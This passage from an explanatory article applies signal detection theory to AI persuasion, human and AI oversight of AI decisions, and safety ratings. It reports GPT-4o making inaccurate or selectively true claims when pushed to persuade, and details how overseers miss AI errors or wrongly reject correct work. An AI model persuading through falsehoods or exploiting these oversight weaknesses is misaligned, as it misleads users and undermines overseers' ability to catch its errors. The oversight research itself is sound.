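| 90% | +9.5 | +6.2 |

Claude was more persuasive than the human in every row, but did more harm only in the first two. These figures assume that people respond to each piece of advice as they did in the quiz, regardless of the adviser's track record.

Making a model more persuasive may make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade did. But with this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

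The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Their study also can't show whether listeners were misled, because most of the opinions had no right answer, and whether an argument's claims are accurate doesn't determine whether its conclusion is true. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, about a third of the usual effect, partly by presenting true facts selectively.

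To show that a more persuasive model is also more misleading, a study has to report how often people follow true and false advice from that model and from the comparison model on the same questions. It also needs people's answers without advice and the share of each model's advice that is false in ordinary use. The rates should be broken down by people's initial confidence and the adviser's record, because both can substantially change F, the rate at which people follow false advice. If F is higher but d′, which measures how well people tell true advice from false, is unchanged, people are following more advice of every kind. This can make them more accurate when the model is nearly always right.

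## Reviewing AI decisions for rare errors

A loan officer or doctor who supervises an AI system must catch its mistakes, which may be rare among hundreds of sound decisions, whereas someone who takes advice from a chatbot can usually ignore it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. This oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", as quoted by Langer, Lazar and Baum. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk systems, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan.

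The duty doesn't apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

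Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer who can notice errors also needs the power to change the outcome, control over their own actions and the right intentions. For example, a reviewer with perfect discrimination cannot stop any wrong decisions if the company ignores their flags.

### What should change d′ and what should change c

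Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using signal detection theory to study overseers in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They group the factors that affect an overseer's sensitivity and response bias into features of the task, the system and the person. Flawed outputs are the signal and flagging an output is a "yes", so a positive c means the overseer leans towards approval.

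The theory predicts that better evidence about an output should raise d′. For example, a loan officer with the applicant's full file can notice that the AI misread a salary, an error that a short summary might hide. Training and enough time should also raise d′. Expectations and consequences should change c instead. An officer who has to write a report for every override will override less often, whether the AI is right or wrong.

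An officer who has heard that the AI is 96% accurate may demand stronger evidence before flagging anything, which raises the criterion c, and may also read the files less carefully, which lowers the sensitivity d′. Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. New instructions may be enough if the bias comes from a high criterion, but officers who have stopped reading the files need more time or fewer cases.

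### Why unfair outputs are harder to detect

An inaccurate output conflicts with a fact, such as whether a patient has a disease. Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before they can say an output is unfair.

Suppose that 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified for a job, and an AI recommends exactly those 100 people. This is fair if equally qualified people should have equal chances, but unfair if the AI should recommend men and women equally often. An overseer who holds the second view will flag some rejections of women. If the reference labels follow the first view, those flags all count as false alarms. This disagreement about fairness will make the overseer's d′ low, even if they understood every case.

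Unfairness may also be invisible in a single decision. Suppose the AI wrongly rejects 20% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men. An overseer who reads one rejected woman's file can see that she is qualified, but not whether the AI would have accepted a man with the same file. The overseer would need results for about 200 qualified applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two error rates. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which overseers can compare groups over days or weeks.

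An overseer's readiness to call a decision unfair matters too. According to *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), researchers have speculated about how sensitivity and response bias affect people's recognition of discrimination, but have only begun to test this with signal detection analyses. For example, an overseer who expects unfairness mainly towards women might flag a woman's rejection on weaker evidence than they would need to flag a man's. That would be a difference in criterion, even if the overseer recognised both kinds of unfairness equally well.

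### The best criterion when errors are rare

The formula for the best response to an AI label assumed that both kinds of error were equally bad, but they rarely are in oversight. If a reviewer misses an error, someone may be wrongly denied a home loan, which is much worse than the ten minutes a colleague may spend checking a false alarm.

A reviewer should flag an output when approving it has the higher expected cost:

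**P(flawed | evidence) × cost of a miss > P(sound | evidence) × cost of a false alarm**

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output is flawed are the odds before seeing the evidence, P(flawed)/P(sound), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the height of the flawed curve divided by the height of the sound curve at that level of evidence. Substituting it into the inequality and rearranging shows that the reviewer should flag an output when the likelihood ratio is greater than

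**β = [P(sound)/P(flawed)] × [cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss]**

To convert β to c, we measure the evidence x from the neutral point, so that the curves have means of d′/2 and −d′/2. The likelihood ratio is then e raised to the power d′x. It equals β at x = c, so

**c = ln β / d′**

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) also uses the probability of a signal, d′, and the ratio of costs and benefits.

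Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 checks 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are flawed. If both errors cost the same, β is 0.98/0.02 = 49 and c is 3.89/1.5 = 2.6. Other costs give very different results:

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best c | Flawed outputs caught (of 200) | Sound outputs flagged (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.6 | about 6 (3%) | 4 (0.04%) |
| 10 times as much | 1.1 | 76 (38%) | 345 (3.5%) |
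| 50 times as much | 0.0 | 155 (78%) | 2,260 (23%) |
| 200 times as much | −0.9 | 191 (95%) | 5,630 (57%) |

The reviewer in the first row is using the best possible criterion if misses and false alarms count equally, even though missing 97% of the errors looks negligent. Flagging more decisions would add more false alarms than it would prevent misses. Still, this review is hardly worth doing, because it produces only two or three more correct verdicts than approving everything.

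When a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is almost exactly neutral. About 15 of every 16 flags are then false alarms, so a manager could easily think the reviewer is too suspicious. But the neutral reviewer's mistakes are as bad as about 4,490 false alarms, compared with 9,680 for the cautious reviewer in the first row and 10,000 for no review.

A reviewer can therefore be right to lean strongly toward one response, and using a neutral criterion can be a serious mistake. Judging a reviewer's c requires deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which depends on values as well as money. Raising d′ helps however the two are weighed. If training raised the reviewer's d′ from 1.5 to 2.5, and misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best criterion would catch 38% of the errors instead of 3%, with only about 25 false alarms.

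### People miss rare targets more often

Psychologists have studied rare targets mainly in visual search, where people look for an object such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The same effect occurs in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

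*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches with targets in 1% to 30% of items to searches with targets in 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one. The standardised difference in criterion (c) was 1.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.46 to 2.14. The difference in sensitivity (d′) was 0.13 and not significant.

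The figure of 1.80 is a standardised difference, which divides the change in c by how much c varies between measurements, so it doesn't mean that the criterion moved 1.8 units on the evidence scale. If c had a standard deviation of 0.4 across people, as it did for the video clips in Xue and colleagues' experiment, the criterion would have moved about 0.7 units. The average may also be too high. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which could be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

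Missing more targets when they are rare isn't necessarily irrational. Suppose Wolfe's observers had also raised false alarms on 7% of the empty images when targets were common, which would give them a d′ of about 2.95. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best criterion for a target rate of 1% would miss 53% of the targets, far more than the 30% the observers missed. But missing a weapon is much worse than checking a bag twice, so real screeners should resist most of this shift in criterion.

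Feedback strengthens the effect. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift in c was larger by 0.97 when people learned after each item whether they had been right. If nearly every item is empty, people keep learning that "nothing there" was the right answer. People who review AI decisions seldom get immediate feedback, so rarity may change their criterion less than laboratory studies suggest. In some tasks without feedback, people broaden a category as its members become rare, which matters more for judgments of harm.

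Observers may also miss rare targets because they get bored and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to this, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If Wolfe's observers had answered "no" without looking on a quarter of the images, their miss rate would have risen from 7% to 30%, matching the actual rise. But their false alarm rate would have dropped only from 7% to 5%, and their d′ would have fallen by about 0.8. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall in d′, so mind wandering probably isn't the whole explanation.

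The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to correct without causing more false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased the detection of rare targets. It also increased false alarms, as we would expect if it mainly moved the criterion.

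A second reviewer may be more useful than catch trials, which are known cases mixed in with the real ones. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding catch trials did not improve on having two people screen each image. If two reviewers each had a d′ of 1.5, made independent mistakes and pooled their evidence, they could reach a combined d′ of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1. Reviewers often find the same cases difficult, so the real gain would be smaller.

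### Reviewers of a failing AI

An AI can also start making mistakes after a long period of good performance. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. In the experiment, its accuracy was 90% in the first ten cases, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

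The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes. Half of the participants had to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which was supposed to keep them alert, but in the last ten cases this group was right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others.

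We can use these figures to estimate how well participants recognised the AI's errors. The AI was always wrong in the last ten cases, so an accuracy of 58% means participants rejected 58% of its wrong answers. If they rejected wrong answers equally often in the first ten cases, they must also have rejected about 16% of the right ones to be 81% accurate. These rates give a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.4. The estimate is rough because the researchers also mismatched the sounds and their visual displays in the last ten cases, which could have made the errors easier or harder to notice.

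A reviewer with a d′ of 1.2 could hardly improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time. Even with the best criterion, which is 1.8 if both kinds of error are equally bad, accuracy would rise only to about 90.4%. The participants overrode the AI too often while it was working well and not often enough after it had failed. A fixed criterion can't be right in both situations, and most participants didn't notice the change.

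Errors can be hard to catch even when they are common. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, gave people guidance, half of it wrong, on whether faces were real or synthetic. Those who believed the guidance came from an AI agreed with 30.5 of the 40 correct pieces and 17.9 of the 40 wrong ones. If we count disagreement as flagging an error, they caught 55% of the errors and had a false-alarm rate of 24%, for a d′ of about 0.85. The results were similar when the guidance supposedly came from a person.

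In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, and teachers could work out from a list of which answers were correct that the student deserved either 8 or 2. When the grade was too harsh, the teachers' corrected grades were further from the fair one if the label said that an AI had given the original grade. The difference was 22% in the paper's regression and 14% in the plain average distances from the fair grade (1.58 and 1.38 points). When the grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

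A general reluctance to correct AI would have affected both kinds of error, so the teachers may instead have found it easier to believe that an AI was strict than that it was lenient. But every grade they reviewed was wrong, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate and can't show whether the label changed d′ or c.

How a system presents information can also affect how well people catch its errors. In *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), researchers at TU Dresden ran two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. One varied the information people received before the task, and the other varied how the extracted information looked during it. Both changes significantly affected error detection. Organisations choosing between such designs should compare d′ as well as the number of errors caught.

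### Using a second system to find errors

A second AI system can warn the reviewer about likely errors. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best reviewer then uses a lower criterion for items with a warning than for items without one.

In the earlier example, the odds that an output was flawed were 1 to 49. Suppose we add a warning system that catches 80% of flawed outputs and raises false alarms on 10% of sound ones. A warning multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.10 = 8, which raises the chance of a flaw from 2% to 14%. The absence of a warning multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.90, which lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer's best criterion c is −1.4 after a warning and 1.0 without one.

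| | Flawed outputs caught (of 200) | Sound outputs flagged (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 155 | 2,260 |
| Warning system alone | 160 | 980 |
| Reviewer with warnings | 174 | 1,090 |

The combination catches the most errors and has less than half as many false alarms as the reviewer alone. The calculation assumes the system and the reviewer make independent mistakes. If both miss the same subtle errors, the reviewer adds less. A reviewer who flags only what the system warns about can't catch any of the errors the system misses.

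OpenAI's 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of computer code, shows why both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate matter. AI critics found more bugs than human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. How much a warning raises the odds of a bug depends on the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate. If a critic catches 90% of bugs but also reports bugs in 45% of bug-free programs, its warnings only double the odds. A critic that catches 60% of bugs and has a 5% false-alarm rate multiplies the odds by 12, although it misses more bugs.

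### AI overseers that reject correct work

Some organisations leave the review entirely to a second AI. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five language models as overseers. In each of 19 tasks, a user asked for a restaurant that met several criteria, such as good food and a low price, and an assistant recommended one. Half of the recommendations violated one criterion, and in each of those cases the overseer saw a customer review that revealed the problem.

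The researchers varied the assistant's account of how it had reached its recommendation, but kept the recommendation and the evidence the same. Every overseer judged each recommendation with no account, a short summary, a step-by-step explanation and a longer version. The longest version stated that the assistant had double-checked the criterion that a wrong recommendation violated.

Chen and colleagues expected that a detailed account might make overseers gullible, but they caught 99.3% of the wrong recommendations without an account and 100% with the longest one. In 98% of these cases they named the criterion that the restaurant had violated. However, longer accounts made three of the models reject many more correct recommendations:

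| Correct recommendations rejected | No account | Longest account | Longest account, reviews labelled by restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B (Alibaba) | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 37% | 58% | 30% |

The rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus models rose less, from 22% to 30% for Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Opus 4.7, and neither trend was statistically significant. Part of the problem was that the reviews in the first two columns didn't show which restaurant they were about. Models gave this as the reason for about 60% of their wrongful rejections. They stopped giving this reason once the reviews were labelled, but longer accounts still increased wrongful rejections by the three susceptible models. Some of these models treated a criterion as violated just because no review confirmed it.

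Chen and colleagues conclude that longer accounts moved the criterion and left discrimination intact. Gemma's results support this, with a d′ of about 1.9 without an account and 2.2 with the longest one. Qwen's results are ambiguous because it rejected every wrong recommendation in both conditions, so its measured hit rate could not rise with its false-alarm rate. After the usual correction for perfect scores, its c falls from −1.29 to −2.05, but its d′ also falls, from about 2.2 to 0.7. A change in the criterion alone would have raised its true hit rate from about 99% to above 99.99%, a difference far too small to detect in 57 judgments per condition.

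For an organisation, the extra rejections matter more when errors are rare. Chen and colleagues calculate that when half of all recommendations are wrong, a detailed account is worth including only if a miss costs at least 15 times as much as a false alarm. If only 2% were wrong and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, adding the account would prevent about 0.3 misses per 1,000 recommendations and cause about 206 more false alarms. The account would then be worth including only if a miss cost more than 700 times as much as a false alarm.

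People may trust long accounts more than short ones. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers, and people who read DeepSeek R1's full reasoning accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than people who saw only the answers. Chen and colleagues didn't test people on the restaurant tasks.

The task also made errors unusually easy to catch. The models were told that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should check its claims against the evidence, which was a handful of short reviews. A person with a long file and little time may take "I have verified the budget" as a reason not to check the evidence in the file, especially if the last hundred outputs were all correct.

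## Rating how severe a harmful output is

The reviewers in these examples could only flag an output or approve it. Companies that collect safety ratings often ask raters to score how harmful an output is instead, for example from 0 ("not harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful"). A group of raters that gives higher scores than another may see more harm in the outputs, or may just use the high numbers more freely. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research proposed two measures of how well scores reflect severity.

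### One criterion per step

A rater on a five-point scale needs four criteria, one for each step between neighbouring scores. Suppose Dana and Eli each rate 100 unsafe and 100 safe images:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, unsafe images | 4 | 12 | 15 | 29 | 40 |
| Dana, safe images | 40 | 29 | 15 | 12 | 4 |
| Eli, unsafe images | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| Eli, safe images | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

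With unsafe images as the signal, each step on Dana's scale gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate:

| Counted as "harmful" | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 4 | 40% | 4% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 or more | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 or more | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 or more | 96% | 60% | 1.5 | −1.0 |

The four points lie on one ROC curve. A third rater, Fay, sees the same evidence but sets all four criteria half a standard deviation lower. Her average score is 2.5, compared with Dana's 2.0, but her points lie on the same curve, so the higher average alone doesn't show that she recognises harm any better.

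Eli also sees the same evidence as Dana. He gives a 0 to everything she scores from 0 to 2, and a 4 to everything she scores 3 or 4. He therefore has only one criterion and one point on the curve, but his d′ is also 1.5.

Raters may also be strict in one respect and lenient in another. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that a reviewer can be stricter than a colleague on graded questions, such as whether a pause was too long, but more lenient about what counts as a deal-breaker. Reviewers differed very little on whether an event, such as a video freezing, had happened. Adding a constant to all of a strict rater's scores would not correct for strictness that varies with the type of question.

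### Two standards of severity

Mishra and colleagues assume that every output has a true severity, which nobody can observe directly, and that each rater perceives it differently. The more severe an output seems to a rater, the more likely the rater is to give it at least a 1, at least a 2 and so on. Unlike the bell-curve model, their model doesn't require normal distributions or a scale that all raters share.

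To test raters, the researchers still need reference labels. They use two kinds:

- Trained raters follow written guidelines and label each output safe or unsafe.
- The rest of the crowd scores the same outputs from 0 to 4, and the researchers turn these scores into yes/no labels. They do this once for each of the four steps and average the results. They leave out the group being tested, so that it isn't compared with itself.

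A rater can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Other models estimate an unknown true label along with each rater's criteria.

### Ordering and discrimination

The first measure, Monotonic Precision Area (MPA), tests whether higher scores go with more severe outputs. For each score, the researchers calculate precision, the share of outputs with that score that are unsafe according to the reference. They compare the precision at each score with the precision at every lower score and add up the differences. If precision drops as the score rises, later comparisons use the highest precision reached so far, which lowers the total. The largest possible total on a 0–4 scale is 6, so they divide by 6 and treat a negative result as 0.

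If a rater uses all five scores and precision (p) never drops, the calculation simplifies to

**MPA = [4(p₄ − p₀) + 2(p₃ − p₁)] / 6**

Dana's precision rises from 4/44 (0.09) at a score of 0 through 0.29, 0.50 and 0.71 to 0.91, so her MPA is 0.68. For Eli, the published code skips the three scores he never uses. That leaves one comparison, between 0.27 and 0.81, so his MPA is 0.54/6, or 0.09.

The second measure, Weighted Recall Area (WRA), tests discrimination. It multiplies the share of unsafe outputs with a given score by the share of safe outputs with a lower score, and adds up the results:

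- **Dana: 0.12 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.69 + 0.29 × 0.84 + 0.40 × 0.96 = 0.78**
- **Eli: 0.69 × 0.84 = 0.58**

This is the chance that a random unsafe output gets a higher score than a random safe one. The usual AUC is the same except that it counts a tie as half, so

**WRA = AUC − ½ × P(tie)**

Mishra and colleagues combine the two measures with a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low.

| | d′ | AUC | WRA | MPA | Harmonic mean |
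|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Fay (all criteria lower) | 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Eli (ends only) | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The combined measure works well for Fay, because her higher scores hardly change it. But Eli's result is less than a quarter of Dana's, even though they perceive the images identically. Mishra and colleagues want to separate how raters use the scale from how they respond to severity, but their measures mix the two for raters like Eli. The low result is still useful to a company that needs finely graded ratings, because Eli's scores contain less information. Asking him to use the middle of the scale might solve the problem.

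WRA also has no fixed value for guessing. Guessing always gives an AUC of 0.5, but it gives a WRA of 0.40 if the rater uses all five scores equally often, and 0.25 if the rater uses only the lowest and highest scores. A WRA slightly below 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a rater does worse than chance.

### Whether AUC is enough

Mishra and colleagues argue that AUC and rank correlations, such as Kendall's τ, don't measure how reliably higher scores indicate greater severity. They simulated 30 raters who scored 1,000 items. In one version, the raters gave high-severity items random scores above 0 and scored everything else 0. Compared with normal scoring, AUC and the rank correlations hardly changed, but MPA dropped considerably.

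AUC does miss fine ordering. If a rater gives every safe output a 0, AUC and WRA are both 1 whether the unsafe outputs all get a 4 or get random scores from 1 to 4. But MPA doesn't measure fine ordering reliably either. A rater who picks 0 or 1 at random for safe outputs and 2, 3 or 4 at random for unsafe ones has a perfect MPA of 1. If precision instead rises evenly, from 0 to 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, MPA is only 0.83.

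The comparison with rank correlation wasn't quite fair, because the researchers calculated every measure against yes/no labels. A rank correlation with a graded reference, such as the average score from other raters, could show whether outputs rated 4 are usually worse than those rated 3.

MPA also depends on the base rate. If 10% of the images were unsafe instead of 50%, and Dana rated safe and unsafe images as before, her MPA would drop from 0.68 to 0.40, while her WRA and AUC would stay the same. Mishra and colleagues also recommend plotting precision for each score, which is more informative than MPA alone, although precision also depends on the base rate.

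### Differences between groups and kinds of harm

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) provides the first dataset, which contains safety ratings of AI-generated images for 1,000 prompts. The crowd raters belonged to 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, such as Latinx men of Generation Z. Five trained raters also judged each image, and on average about four of them agreed. When several people from a group rated an image, Mishra and colleagues used the group's most common score, so the results describe groups rather than typical individuals.

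With the trained raters as the reference, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA but about the same WRA as the others. They distinguished safe from unsafe images about as well as the other groups did, but their higher scores less reliably indicated greater severity under the guidelines. For East Asian raters as a whole, precision didn't rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3.

The results also varied by the kind of harm:

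| | Sexual: MPA | Sexual: WRA | Violent: MPA | Violent: WRA | Bias: MPA | Bias: WRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Both measures were higher for sexual images than for images showing violence or bias. Mishra and colleagues say the results for bias were low because bias is harder to judge objectively. That is plausible, but the results for violence and bias differ mainly in MPA, so the same gap could appear if a smaller share of the bias images were unsafe.

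They also report that Latinx and Black raters were the most responsive to bias. The evidence for Black raters is weak, because their harmonic mean was 0.296, compared with 0.294 for White raters, and each figure has a margin of error of up to 0.01. Men and women didn't differ significantly for any kind of harm. Generation X had the highest MPA of the three age groups for sexual images and bias.

The second dataset, from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), contains 107,620 online comments that people rated for toxicity. Here Mishra and colleagues used the rest of the crowd as the reference. MPA was lower for LGBTQ+ groups and for groups to whom religion was important. Groups aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined results, perhaps because they knew the slang on the websites the comments came from.

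### Disagreement or poor discrimination

A group of raters that objects to a stereotype the guidelines allow will seem bad at recognising harm, just as an overseer with a different view of fairness seems bad at spotting unfair decisions.

The results for Black raters suggest that this happened. Their groups had the lowest MPA and WRA when the rest of the crowd supplied the reference, but not when the trained raters did. Black raters also agreed with one another (0.257) more than with other groups (0.230), and they were the only ethnic group for whom this difference remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Random scoring would have lowered both figures, so part of their low result probably reflects a shared view that other groups don't hold. East Asian and Latinx raters each agreed with other groups about as much as with their own, so there is less reason to attribute their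 low MPA to a shared view.

Mishra and colleagues anticipate the objection and write that nobody should use the measures to exclude a group. They recommend inspecting the outputs that groups rate differently and interviewing raters or doing other qualitative research. If the differences reflect a distinct view of harm, they say developers should include those ratings in training, with suitable weights. They propose choosing the most responsive raters from every group.

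Choosing the raters in each group who best match the rest of the crowd keeps every group represented, but it may remove the disagreement within each group. The Black raters who best match the crowd are least likely to express the view that sets their group apart. A company could avoid this by comparing each candidate with other members of the same group. This would mostly remove people whose scores nobody shares, though it could still remove a thoughtful person with an unusual view.

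*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues) distinguishes three causes of disagreement about safety, each with its own remedy. Misunderstandings of the task call for better quality control, and vague rules need clearer wording. When raters hold different values, developers have to decide how to include those values. A low WRA alone doesn't show which cause is responsible.

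### When threats become rare

Even a single rater's standard of harm can change over time. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces, ranging from unthreatening to very threatening, and asked whether each person was a threat. At first, half of the faces came from the threatening end of the range. For some participants, that share then dropped gradually to 6%, and they began to call faces threatening that they had previously considered harmless. Participants for whom the share stayed at 50% didn't change their judgments.

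The same thing happened with ethical decisions. Another 84 students approved or rejected 240 proposals for scientific experiments. When the share of unethical proposals dropped from 33% to 4%, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as one to give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching.

In a simpler task, participants judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rare, they called more purple dots blue. The effect persisted when the researchers told them that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. When blue dots became more common instead, the effect reversed.

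People looking for weapons in X-rays usually do the opposite, missing a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe the contrast as a shift towards a conservative criterion in visual search and a liberal one in Levari's task. Feedback may explain part of the difference, since it strengthens the shift in visual search and Levari's procedure didn't include any. Safety raters seem closer to Levari's participants because they have no objectively right answer to learn from.

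There is no objectively correct answer to whether a face is threatening, so Levari and colleagues didn't calculate d′ or c. We also can't tell from the results whether participants lowered their standard for calling a face threatening or whether an ambiguous face really looked more menacing among friendly ones. Either effect in people rating AI outputs would make a safer model look worse than it is.

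### Comparing a model with its safer successor

The closest large test on AI outputs concerns quality, not harm. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous chatbots' answers. They included only models that hadn't changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

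People remained about as good at telling the models apart throughout 2024. The stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that named a winner, with no trend over the year. The change also occurred within individual voters, as far as their network addresses could identify them, so new and stricter users weren't the only cause. Harder questions could also have contributed, but controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty made little difference.

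Chen and colleagues suggest that people's standards rose as AI improved, which resembles Levari's finding. But model quality rose almost steadily over time, so the data can't separate the effect of better models from the effects of other changes over the same months. The data also can't distinguish whether people raised their standards or examined the answers more closely.

For the 14 pairs, the increase corresponds to a shift in criterion of about 0.3 standard deviations. A shift of that size could hide more than half of a safety improvement. Suppose raters call 16% of a model's outputs harmful, and its successor's outputs are half a standard deviation less severe on average. If the raters' criterion stayed the same, they would call 7% of the new outputs harmful. If it dropped by 0.3 standard deviations, they would call 12% harmful.

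This can make published comparisons of successive models hard to interpret. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave two generations of models the same 726 prompts, which testers had written to provoke harmful answers. One panel of 17 people rated the older models' answers on a five-point scale, and a different panel of 12 later rated the newer models' answers.

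| | At least mildly harmful | At least moderately harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15% → 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 11% → 19% | 6% → 8% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 53% → 43% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 27% |

Ford and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer is at least mildly harmful, and conclude that GPT and Claude became more vulnerable. For GPT, whether vulnerability rose or fell depends on which step of the scale counts as harmful. The second panel may have been more inclined to call an answer mildly harmful. Raters also had many more real answers to object to from GPT-5, because flat refusals made up under 1% of its ratings, compared with 63% for GPT-4o.

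A stricter second panel can't explain all the changes in the ratings, because the ratings for Pixtral and Qwen improved, but it could have made those improvements look smaller than they were. Neither panel rated answers from both generations, so the data can't separate a change in the models from a difference between the panels.

Keeping the same raters wouldn't fully solve this, because they could all drift together. *Reliability of AI Agents* points out that shared drift looks exactly like a change in the AI. Using some of the old model's answers as anchors would help. Chen and colleagues used unchanged models as anchors. When they subtracted the drift measured on other models, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes for the 18 models with the most data fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

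Automated judges need the same check. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses anchor items to distinguish a change in an AI system from a change in the language model that scores it, and reports that a new version of the judge raised scores on all kinds of questions. The rarity of harmful content may affect models differently from people. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), language models searching a long text for harmful sentences labeled sentences harmful more readily as harm became more common. A judge that reads many outputs at once could therefore exaggerate a safety improvement that human raters would understate.

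The anchors have to include borderline cases. Levari's participants changed their judgments mainly about stimuli near the middle of the continuum, so obviously harmless or dangerous anchors could get the same ratings every month even as raters' standard for the cases in between shifted.

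## Estimating rater thresholds when safety ratings have no answer key

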